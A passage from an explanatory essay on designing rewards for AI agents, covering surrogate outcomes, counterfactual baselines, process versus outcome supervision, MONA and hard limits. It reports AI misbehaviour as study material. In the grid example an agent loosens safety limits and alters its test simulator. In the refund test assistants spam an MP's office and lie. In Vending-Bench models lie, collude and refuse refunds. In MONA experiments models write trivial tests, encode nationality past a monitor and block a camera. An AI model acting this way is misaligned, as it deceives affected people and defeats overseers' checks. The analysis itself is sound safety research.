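| Spending algorithm | Extra help for the sickest patients | Cost of care | Illness in people who get little care |
| ARMMAN | Healthy mothers and babies | Weeks in which a mother hears more than 30 seconds of a message | Whether she follows the advice |
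| Oralytics | Healthy teeth | Good brushing | Decay that appears years later |

Phone logs and sensors are harder to falsify than a form that staff fill in, because the agent doesn't write them. But they can still be misleading, since a mother who answers a call and puts the phone down on the table counts as a listener after 30 seconds.

### Predicting the long term from early results

Both programmes reward behaviour because health takes too long to change. Listening and brushing are surrogates, early measurements that stand in for later outcomes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give a method for combining several surrogates into one prediction. It needs an experiment with the new service, in which only the early results are in so far, and a set of older records that contain both early results and the long-term outcome. Then:

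index = average long-term outcome of people in the older records who had the same early results and background

estimated effect = average index with the service − average index without it

One of their examples is smaller school classes. Suppose, with invented figures, that in the older records each extra point on a maths test goes with a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the share of pupils who finish school, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 0.6. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted rise in the share who finish school is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 percentage points.

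The prediction is right on average only under strong assumptions. People who got the service must not differ from the rest in ways the records leave out, which a randomised trial ensures. The service must affect the long-term outcome only through the early results in the index, an assumption called surrogacy. The early results must also predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Nobody can test these assumptions with the two sets of data alone, because the long-term outcome is missing for everyone in the experiment.

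Surrogacy can fail even when the surrogate has predicted well for years. In another of their examples, people who click on informative adverts often go on to buy the product. If the advertiser switches to clickbait, it gets more clicks but no more purchases. Adding time spent on the website to the index reduces the error, because clickbait is less likely to hold people's attention.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another danger, that the older records will exaggerate how much a rise in activity affects retention if something unrecorded, such as free time, makes people both more active now and more likely to stay. In the worst case, a change raises early activity but lowers long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

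### How well the index predicts

Athey and colleagues tested their index on GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The team set the long-term results aside and tried to predict them from Riverside's early results and from records from three other places.

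| Quarters of early results used | Average effect on employment so far | Prediction from the index | Actual nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points | 6.4 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the index's estimate was very close to the actual long-term effect. Assuming that the early effect would last would have led to an overestimate of more than 80%, because the benefit faded.

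The team used the long-term results to test the assumptions. Surrogacy held up well at six quarters, but comparability did not, since the employment rate in Riverside was about 1 percentage point lower than elsewhere among people with the same early results. The prediction was still accurate because the error was the same size in both groups and cancelled when one was subtracted from the other. The errors might not cancel in a programme that worked differently.

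The surrogate index has performed less well in other tests. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried it on nine long trials in poorer countries and found that it underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used two weeks of data from Netflix experiments to predict results at two months. Of the changes the index favoured, 79% also passed the two-month test, but the index missed 35% of all the changes that passed.

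*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is more relevant to a reward function because it used the index to choose actions as well as estimate effects. The study used the index to decide which of a newspaper's subscribers should get discounts. The resulting policy outperformed the newspaper's existing practice, while a policy based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform it.

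Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 specialists, mostly from online platforms. Most thought that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. The exceptions often involved the quality of what users see. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, for example, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. The specialists acknowledged that little systematic public evidence shows how common such reversals are.

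### A surrogate that improved while patients died

In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test this. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes how the trial randomly assigned 1,498 patients to a placebo or to one of two drugs, encainide and flecainide. All the patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour.

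The researchers enrolled only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats, so the surrogate had improved in everyone. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that heart rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups but killed more of the patients on the drugs. The drugs also caused harm that did not act through the extra beats, so suppressing those beats failed as a surrogate for survival. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because more of the patients taking it died.

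*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a smaller trial in which 9 of 48 patients on the drug lorcainide died within six weeks, against 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients whom the researchers could still measure at that point, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm problems, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers called lorcainide an effective drug for heart rhythm. Some of the improvement may have come from the deaths, since a patient who has died no longer counts as having a rhythm problem. For the same reason, the charity should include clients who drop out when it calculates its averages.

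CAST doesn't prove that these drugs harm everyone. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that few CAST patients had undergone procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, and that guidelines later extended the warning to people unlike those in the trial.

An agent trained on a surrogate is more likely to run into this problem than a doctor choosing between two drugs, because it tries many more actions and repeats those that raise the surrogate. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, users' activity after seven days has predicted their activity after 60 days in past experiments. If a team starts sending users a notification every seven days, it will raise seven-day activity, but there is little reason to expect 60-day activity to change.

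The charity can reduce this risk by including early signs of harm in the index, such as hospital visits and requests to stop the calls. It also needs to follow a random sample of clients until the long-term outcome is known, and keep those results out of training. If the index rises for a year but the outcomes of that year's clients don't improve, the index is no longer a reliable guide to long-term outcomes.

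### Letting people rate advice after the fact

Even a delay of a few days can distort the reward. A chatbot that recommends televisions usually gets its rating at the end of the conversation, before the customer has seen the television. The rating therefore depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise it by making false promises, as the booking assistant did when it claimed bookings it hadn't made.

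Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots on simulated hindsight instead. After each conversation, a language model playing the customer decides what to buy. It judges the conversation only after a simulation shows how the purchase turned out, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer asked for. The simulated result doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so a false promise can't improve it.

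The team then asked 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 if a purchase fails the customer's requirement and 0 if the customer buys nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. By this measure, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off on average buying nothing, yet they rated it slightly higher at the time.

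This is a large improvement, but the setting was favourable. A table listed each product's features, so the simulation could look up whether a television met the requirement. No such table exists for whether a phone call will prevent a stroke. The models were also small. A chatbot that can't influence the simulation by talking can still exploit the simulation's errors. If the simulation wrongly treated every expensive television as reliable, training would favour recommending expensive ones.

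Hindsight also doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. A customer who is happy with her television might have picked the same one without any advice.

### Three clients and one call

The charity has the same problem with clients who would have been fine without a call. Suppose a nurse has time for one call today, and three clients have these chances of a good result:

| Client | Chance without a call | Chance with a call | Reward for making the call | Expected reward for a good result after the call | Expected reward for the difference |
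|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If the agent gets a point for each call, it has no reason to call one person over another. If it gets a point for each good result among the people it calls, it picks A, who hardly needs help. This is creaming, and the agent would learn it without any concept of an easy client. If its reward is the difference the call makes to the result, it picks B, who gains 15 times as much as A.

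Calling whoever is worst off would also be a mistake here, because that person is C. The American hospitals could have made the same mistake even with a perfect prediction of illness. There may be good moral reasons to help C anyway, but the charity would have to include them in the reward, for example by giving more weight to good results for people in C's position.

The charity can also get the right choice without estimating any counterfactual, by rewarding the total number of good results among all three clients, whether or not they got the call. The expected total is 1.32 if the nurse calls A, 1.60 if she calls B and 1.35 if she calls C. Subtracting the 1.30 expected with no call lowers all three totals equally, so it can't change their order. Potential-based shaping preserves the order of policies in a similar way.

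The drawback of rewarding the total number of good results is noise. In a programme with 7,668 clients who each have an even chance of a good result, the total typically varies by about 44 through luck alone, so the 0.3 extra good results from one well-chosen call would be almost impossible to detect. An agent can learn much faster if the reward estimates the difference a call makes for each client separately, provided the estimates are good.

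### ARMMAN's calls to mothers

ARMMAN's system combines these two approaches. Each week it gives every mother in the programme a state s, which is 1 if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds and 0 if she didn't. The reward is simply:

R(s) = s

The system adds this up over all mothers and over time, so calling a woman who would have listened anyway adds nothing to the total. To choose whom to call, it estimates how likely each mother is to start, continue or stop listening, both with a call and without one. It uses these estimates to calculate a score for each mother, called the Whittle index. If the planner were paid a subsidy for not calling a mother this week, her index would be the smallest subsidy that made calling and not calling her equally attractive. The system puts the mothers with the highest scores on the call list.

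Looking ahead matters because many mothers start listening again without a call. Suppose Dina and Esha have both stopped. Dina has a 70% chance of starting again each week, and a call would make it certain. Esha will never start again without a call, but a call has a 20% chance of bringing her back. Assume that both keep listening once they return. A planner that considers only next week would call Dina, because the call raises her chance of listening by 0.3, compared with 0.2 for Esha. Over ten weeks, however, calling Dina adds only about 0.4 weeks of listening on average, while calling Esha adds 2. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) found that in simulations with many mothers like Dina, a short-sighted planner could do worse than one that picked mothers at random.

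Their randomised trial divided 23,003 mothers into three groups for seven weeks. In one group, health workers made about 225 calls a week to mothers the system chose. In another, they made the same number of calls to mothers in order of enrolment. The third group got no extra calls. Listening usually declines over time, so the researchers counted the weeks of listening lost compared with the start. The group without extra calls lost 1,944 weeks. The group called on the system's advice lost 622 fewer (32%), and the group called in order of enrolment lost 101 fewer (5%).

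That is about 0.4 weeks of listening saved per call with the system and 0.06 without it. The system's improvement over no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044), but the evidence that it did better than calling in enrolment order was weaker (p = 0.098).

A second trial, with 9,000 mothers, tested a change in how the system learns. The original version predicted each mother's behaviour as accurately as possible, then used the predictions to choose whom to call. The new version, called decision-focused learning, adjusted the predictions to produce better choices, even if some became less accurate, since an error about a mother whom nobody was going to call does no harm. The new version prevented 31% of the losses and the older approach 10%. That 10% is well below the 32% in the first trial, so either figure could be partly luck.

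### Did more listening improve health?

*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) reports that until 2024 researchers had judged the system only by how much mothers listened. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in health behaviour in a trial with 34,453 mothers. The researchers randomly assigned the mothers to a group that could receive calls or one that could not, and ran the system on both. Nobody made the calls in the second group, but the system's list identified the mothers who would have received them. Interviewers who didn't know which group a mother was in later asked her 23 questions.

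The team highlights three results from the first two of its three cohorts:

| Question | No calls | Calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Verma and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that this research confirmed a link between listening and better health behaviour. Only two of the 23 questions had results below p = 0.05, and about one would be expected to by chance. The iron result doesn't meet that standard. The team found no significant difference in the third cohort and attributes this to those mothers already listening more. That may be right, but the explanation came after the result.

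The comparison also lost some of the benefit of randomisation. Health workers tried to call 4,495 mothers, but the team considered only the 3,469 who picked up. The comparison group still included mothers who wouldn't have picked up, who may be less organised or have less access to a phone. Everyone had to answer the survey call, which removes some of this difference but probably not all.

The question about birth weight is harder to interpret because an answer counted as correct only if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kg. The team treats it as a test of the mother's knowledge, but about 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight. The result may therefore mean that the babies were heavier, which would matter more than a gain in knowledge, or it may be chance.

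Listening may still be a reasonable reward. Earlier evaluations found that the messages improved mothers' knowledge and care of their babies, so more listening should help. But the health study compared the system's calls with no calls, so it can't show that choosing mothers by predicted listening improves health more than choosing them another way. The mothers who are easiest to bring back to the messages may not be those who most need the advice.

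### When the baseline is wrong

A reward for the difference is only as accurate as the estimate of what would have happened without the call. Suppose the charity uses outdated records and estimates A's chance without a call at 0.50 instead of 0.90. The call to A then appears to add 0.42, and the agent picks A over B. Any estimate for A below 0.62 would have this effect.

Estimates can also go wrong because of whom the nurses called in the past. If they usually phoned people who sounded ill, the people they didn't call were healthier than B, even if their records look the same. The charity might then put B's chance without a call at 0.58, so the call would appear to add only 0.02 and the agent would pick C.

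If every baseline is 0.1 too low, all three calls look better by the same amount, so the agent still picks B and the error does no harm. But if the agent can also decide to make no call, it will make too many calls.

Random errors are more dangerous when there are many clients, because the agent picks whoever has the most favourable error. Suppose 1,000 clients are like A, with a true gain of 0.02, and the errors in their baselines have a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest estimated gain among them will typically be about 0.34, more than B's true gain. The agent would then use its calls on clients who only appear to need them.

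The most reliable correction is to choose some people at random and not call them. Leaving 100 clients like B uncalled would give their baseline to within about 9 percentage points, but would mean about 30 fewer good results. That is a real loss, though a charity that can't call everyone already leaves most of its clients uncalled and could choose some of them at random with little further loss.

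### When the agent can change the baseline

The agent could also make the baseline worse. Suppose the charity sets the baseline from the client's behaviour the previous week, and the agent controls routine text reminders as well as calls. If it withholds A's reminder one week, her chance of a good result falls from 0.90 to 0.40. A call the next week raises it to 0.92, and the agent gets credit for the increase of 0.52. Over the two weeks, A's expected number of good results is 1.32 instead of 1.80, but the agent has earned more than it would have by calling B. This is a subtler version of breeding rats for the bounty, and an agent could learn to do it without anyone noticing that the reminders had stopped.

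A comparison group is also open to manipulation if the agent serves the people in it. Suppose the reward compares B with a similar client who gets no call. If the agent neglects that client until her chance falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the measured difference rises from 0.30 to 0.50, although B is no better off.

The charity can avoid both problems by setting each baseline before the agent first acts, or by using a comparison group that the agent never deals with. Liang and colleagues protected their reward in a similar way by keeping the chatbot's claims out of the simulation. A fixed baseline goes out of date, so the charity would have to update it with data on people the agent can't influence. It should also track the total number of good results among all clients, which falls when the agent neglects A.

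### Charging for the interruption

Even a useful call interrupts someone, and people who get too many stop answering. ARMMAN allowed only one call per mother in its health study. Oralytics, which can message its users twice a day, puts a price on the interruption instead. Its reward for each brushing session has the form:

reward = brushing quality − cost of the message

Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The cap stops the app from gaining reward by getting people to brush for ten minutes. The cost is zero if the app sends no message. If it does send one, the cost is:

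ξ₁ × (1 if the user has been brushing well and getting frequent messages, otherwise 0) + ξ₂ × (1 if the user has been getting very frequent messages, otherwise 0)

The designers choose ξ₁ and ξ₂, both in seconds of brushing. If a message would add 6 seconds on average and the penalty for sending it is 10, the expected reward is higher if the app doesn't send it.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain why the reward needs the cost term. A message sent today can make later messages less effective, but the algorithm can't easily learn about such delayed effects because it has to be simple enough to run unattended on sparse, noisy data. The cost term adds an estimate of these effects to the immediate reward.

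That estimate is mostly judgement. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes a planned trial with about 70 users, each with 140 occasions for a message over ten weeks. The earlier data came from 32 people who had received no messages, so it couldn't show how quickly messages become annoying. The designers tested different penalties for sending a message in a simulation, but the simulation had to assume how quickly users would become annoyed. Because the penalty is a guess, brushing quality alone is the better measure of whether the app worked.

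The charity could base its charge for each call on how many clients quit because of the calls. If one call in 100 makes a client quit, and each client who quits means five fewer good results, the charge should be 0.05. The call to B still has a net gain of 0.25. The call to C only breaks even, and the call to A does more harm than good, so a nurse with time left after phoning B should not phone A.

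## Why results alone are not a safe target

The charity tried to reward its agent for healthier clients instead of completed calls. Public managers hear similar advice to move from outputs to outcomes. Some AI safety researchers recommend nearly the opposite, that developers reward an agent for taking sound steps and be wary of training it on results.

This conflict is partly about words, because machine-learning researchers often use "outcome" to mean a finished piece of work. The rest of the conflict is real, because a payer who rewards results leaves the provider free to choose the means. That freedom is fairly safe with a job centre, whose staff have to obey the law, usually care about their clients and can only do so much in a day. A reward function for an AI agent contains none of these restraints unless the designer adds them.

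### The case for supervising steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argue for process supervision in *The spectrum* (2022). They point out that people often trust a result because they understand how it came about. Before the James Webb Space Telescope had taken a picture, engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it.

An AI system could earn trust in the same way. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, it could define the question, search for studies, discard the badly designed ones and combine the rest. A reviewer could check each step without waiting to see whether the person feels better. Checking the steps matters most for questions such as the effect of a policy over 30 years, where nobody can collect enough results to train on.

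They also argue that a measure of results can be gamed because it can't fully separate things that are good from things that only seem good. If corrupting a sensor is an easier way to raise the measure than doing the job, they expect a capable enough system to corrupt the sensor eventually.

Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training on results is very tempting, because a developer can nearly always raise a chosen metric by adjusting the whole system to it. But this changes each part of the system, and a part may stop doing the job that made it understandable. Research on images and language moved toward training whole systems on results, and the more structured systems in those fields became much worse than their rivals.

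Some early evidence for process supervision came from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but that it was unknown how far this would hold in other fields. Mathematics is a favourable case because a reviewer can tell whether one line follows from the last, whereas it is harder to judge whether an email to an angry customer was a sound step.

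### A theorem about rewarding only outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that rewarding outcomes alone is dangerous. They call a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

In their model, a designer's true preferences are too complicated to write down, so the designer gives the agent a fixed proxy reward. The agent learns exactly how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

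They define a catastrophe as an average result below a chosen threshold between two reference values. The first is roughly the value of things as they stand, defined as the best that an agent could do while knowing nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there. The second is the value that a very capable agent would produce by pursuing a goal unrelated to those wishes. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

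The main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ ε)

D(V ‖ ε) = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

V is the threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. ε is the average value of pursuing the unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. An agent has some chance of being able to bring about a given outcome if it tried, and that chance can be averaged over the environments it might face. p is the highest such average for any single outcome.

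With invented values of V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A person's yes-or-no judgement carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million judgements.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer has to rank outcomes before anyone knows which ones the agent can reach. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the proxy must identify about a million of them to make it likely that the agent can reach at least one.

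Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. Most outages occur because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. They describe how an agent rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests could loosen these limits, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed. Outages would become less frequent, but the risk of a huge blackout would grow.

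The failure is plausible, but the huge numbers depend on the strong assumption that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would give the agent no information about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad. The proof also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are achievable, and that the agent maximises the proxy perfectly.

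A second version of the theorem relaxes the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. Here p is the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable, which is doubtful for broad groups. A competent agent could almost always run the grid for a day without a blackout, even though no agent could deliberately produce one exact day of grid records. If p is 0.9, the requirement falls from 4 million bits to 4.4 bits.

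### Limiting capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer provides, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation that does better than the starting point. The agent maximises:

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from its starting behaviour

A higher λ means stronger optimisation. Developers do something similar to lowering λ when they penalise a language model for moving away from its earlier behaviour or stop its training early.

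Suppose, with invented figures, that a help-desk agent has a million possible policies and starts by choosing one at random. Of these, 799,999 are ordinary, with a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0. Another 200,000 are better, and score 1 on both. The last one exploits a loophole, with a proxy score of 3 and a true value of −100. The formula makes each policy's probability proportional to e raised to the power λ × its proxy score:

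| λ | Chance of a better policy | Chance of the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.0001% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.02% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.2% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 92% | 1.4% | −0.45 |
| 6 | 55% | 45% | −44 |

The true value peaks at about 0.70 just before λ reaches 3. The average proxy score rises all the way down the table, so a designer who watched only the proxy could not tell when to stop. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists but gives no method for finding it. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy as people see what the agent does, as another remedy. Their theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes the reward is fixed in advance.

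### A narrow agent with wide tools

Suppose a shop's support agent can look up orders, write to the customer who contacted it and refund up to $50. The shop can describe most of the possible outcomes beforehand, and the agent can nearly always reach an acceptable one. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect catastrophe, but the shop's reward may still be a bad one, because a proxy can contain enough information in total and still score refunds wrongly.

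The damage is also limited in scale. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes harm from catastrophe with the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. The result is worse than having no robot, but it does not come close to undoing the benefits of past human activity. A support agent that wrongly refuses refunds is closer to this kind of harm than to a catastrophe.

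A narrow task protects much less if the agent has broad tools. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. They could read the live web and send email, though the testers intercepted every message and simulated the replies. In 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, including 50 to one member of parliament's office. Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the user's mother's illness and falsely blamed it for the late request. Three assistants threatened to go to court.

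None of this was catastrophic, but few people would want it done on their behalf for £350. The user had asked for a result, and the assistants had little except their earlier training to stop them.

### Agents scored on their bank balance

A business owner can measure profit far more easily than a hospital can measure health. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests an AI model by having it run a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

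The score has no separate term for customers. Refunding $3 for a faulty drink lowers the balance by $3, so refusing raises the score unless unhappy customers buy less afterwards. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average results from September, along with conduct from these runs and from games in which models competed at the same location:

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
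|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

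Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the previous supplier had charged the lower amounts.

The most successful model never lied, so a high score doesn't require misconduct. But an owner who saw only the balances couldn't tell GPT-6 Astra's conduct from GPT-6 Sol's. The balance was a fairly accurate measure of what the owner wanted, though it left out the effect on everyone else.

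Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models misbehave if their training rewarded it, and then justify it to themselves. This is plausible, but the test was run only on finished models, so it can't establish how training led to this behavior.

A newer result raises doubts about what the simulation measures. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November and suspected all year that it was taking a test. It recalled details from a paper about the benchmark, and thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices. A model that thinks its customers are fake may treat them worse than it would treat real ones, or better because it thinks someone is watching. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids part of this problem by having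 AIs compete for profit with real businesses, where a refused refund would affect a real person.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a way to train agents on approval of their steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses each action to maximise the rewards from that step and every later one:

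rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

Under MONA, training considers only the current step:

immediate rewardᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is a reviewer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the reviewer can recognise as useful. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that would succeed later.

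Google DeepMind researchers compared this with ordinary training in three experiments. The first two used the same step rewards for both methods.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better code.

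Another model handled simulated loan applications by rewriting each one without the applicant's nationality, then deciding from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and scored about as well as possible without using it.

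In the third experiment, a simple grid game, an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both blocks in, while the MONA agent pushed in one block and stopped.

These tasks are small, and the models are old. But the comparison is fair, because in the first two experiments removing the reward for long plans was enough to prevent the tricks, without the reviewers detecting or punishing them.

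### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good plan if the reviewer can't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in one game against Lee Sedol baffled experts but turned out to be excellent. MONA would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play that move. Missing such plans matters little when an agent handles refunds, but it could matter a great deal when an agent is searching for a new drug.

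Inaccurate approval also reduces performance. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the grid game, the agent sometimes had to plan several steps ahead to finish the task. A developer can compromise by counting real rewards for the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. Counting real rewards over more steps generally improved performance in the game, but also made the camera trick more likely.

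In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring, rather than MONA, as the first step for the systems of the time. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors. That exception covers more cases now that agents can do a day's work alone.

MONA also conflicts with the hindsight training in the previous section, where chatbots gave better advice once their ratings depended on how a purchase turned out. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ratings based on results can bring multi-step tricks back. In the loan task, they based the agent's ratings on the decision that a separate, unchanging model then made. The agent again learned to pass on nationality without the monitor noticing, this time to the other model.

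The two findings are compatible. MONA doesn't prevent tricks within a single conversation, such as a false promise about a television, and the chatbot could influence the simulated purchase only through its advice. Hindsight is more dangerous when an agent can tamper with whatever produces the result.

### Approved steps can become outputs again

One objection to rewarding steps is that a step is just another output. A provider paid for each visit makes more visits, so an agent given approval for each step might take more steps. It might also learn what reviewers like to see, just as support agents could learn to write confident answers that pass Zendesk's check.

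The objection is right about ordinary training, which adds up the rewards for each step. Suppose an agent settles a refund in three steps that a reviewer scores at 0.9 each, for a total of 2.7. Ten needless database lookups at 0.3 each would add another 3, more than doubling the reward. MONA removes this particular incentive by having the agent consider each step's reward separately. When the agent compares a step toward the refund worth 0.9 with a lookup worth 0.3, it chooses the step toward the refund.

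A good judgement also differs from a count in what the reviewer asks. *Process Orientation*, an essay on management, proposes looking at an employee's individual decisions and asking whether each was right given what the person knew at the time. A count only establishes that something happened:

| Step | What a count records | What a reviewer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a motorbike to a stroke patient | One response within the limit | Poor, because she needs transport to hospital |
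| Prescribing antibiotics for a viral sore throat | One prescription | Needless, and possibly harmful |
| Looking up the same order twice | Two checks | The second added nothing |

This advantage lasts only while the reviewer thinks about each case. If a clinician confirms a software refusal every 20 seconds, the number of confirmations measures only signatures. The reviewer also shouldn't earn more by approving, and needs evidence from a source other than the agent, such as the database's log.

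Careful reviewers can still be wrong. A cardiologist in the early 1980s would probably have approved of the heart rhythm drugs that CAST later found to increase deaths. Agents can also exploit reviewers' mistakes, and MONA leaves them a motive to persuade the reviewer. MONA also doesn't stop a coding agent from writing, in one step, a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

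### Limits that outrank the task

Some actions are bad enough that no result should justify them. A penalty may not prevent them, because a large enough gain can outweigh it. If finishing a task earns a reward of 10 and breaking a rule carries a penalty of 4, an agent does better on average by breaking the rule whenever that raises its chance of success by more than 40 percentage points. A fixed limit forbids the action whatever it would achieve.

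A developer could write such limits into a model's instructions and rank them above finishing the task. For example, the model might have to accept being shut down midway, and to fail the task rather than work around a restriction.

Written rules work only as well as the model follows them. Roth and colleagues found that forbidding shortcuts reduced cheating in every model they tested but didn't eliminate it. Where possible, developers should enforce limits in software that the agent can't change. For example, an agent can't send 50 emails to a member of parliament if it has no access to the address.

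Limits can have loopholes too. If a shop caps each refund at $50, an agent can pay out $200 in four parts, so the cap should apply to the total for each customer. Limits also block some actions the shop would have approved. The agent therefore needs a way to ask a person for an exception, and asking should earn some reward, or the agent will have a reason to avoid it.

### Using all three together

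Results, approval and limits fail in different ways, so a developer can use each to make up for the others' weaknesses. Ought describes a design for a business adviser that combines approval with results. The system proposes actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, and uses a prediction of long-term results only to choose between those that look about equally good.

Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle, and the support agent has four options. The figures are again invented, and the result is whether the ticket stays closed:

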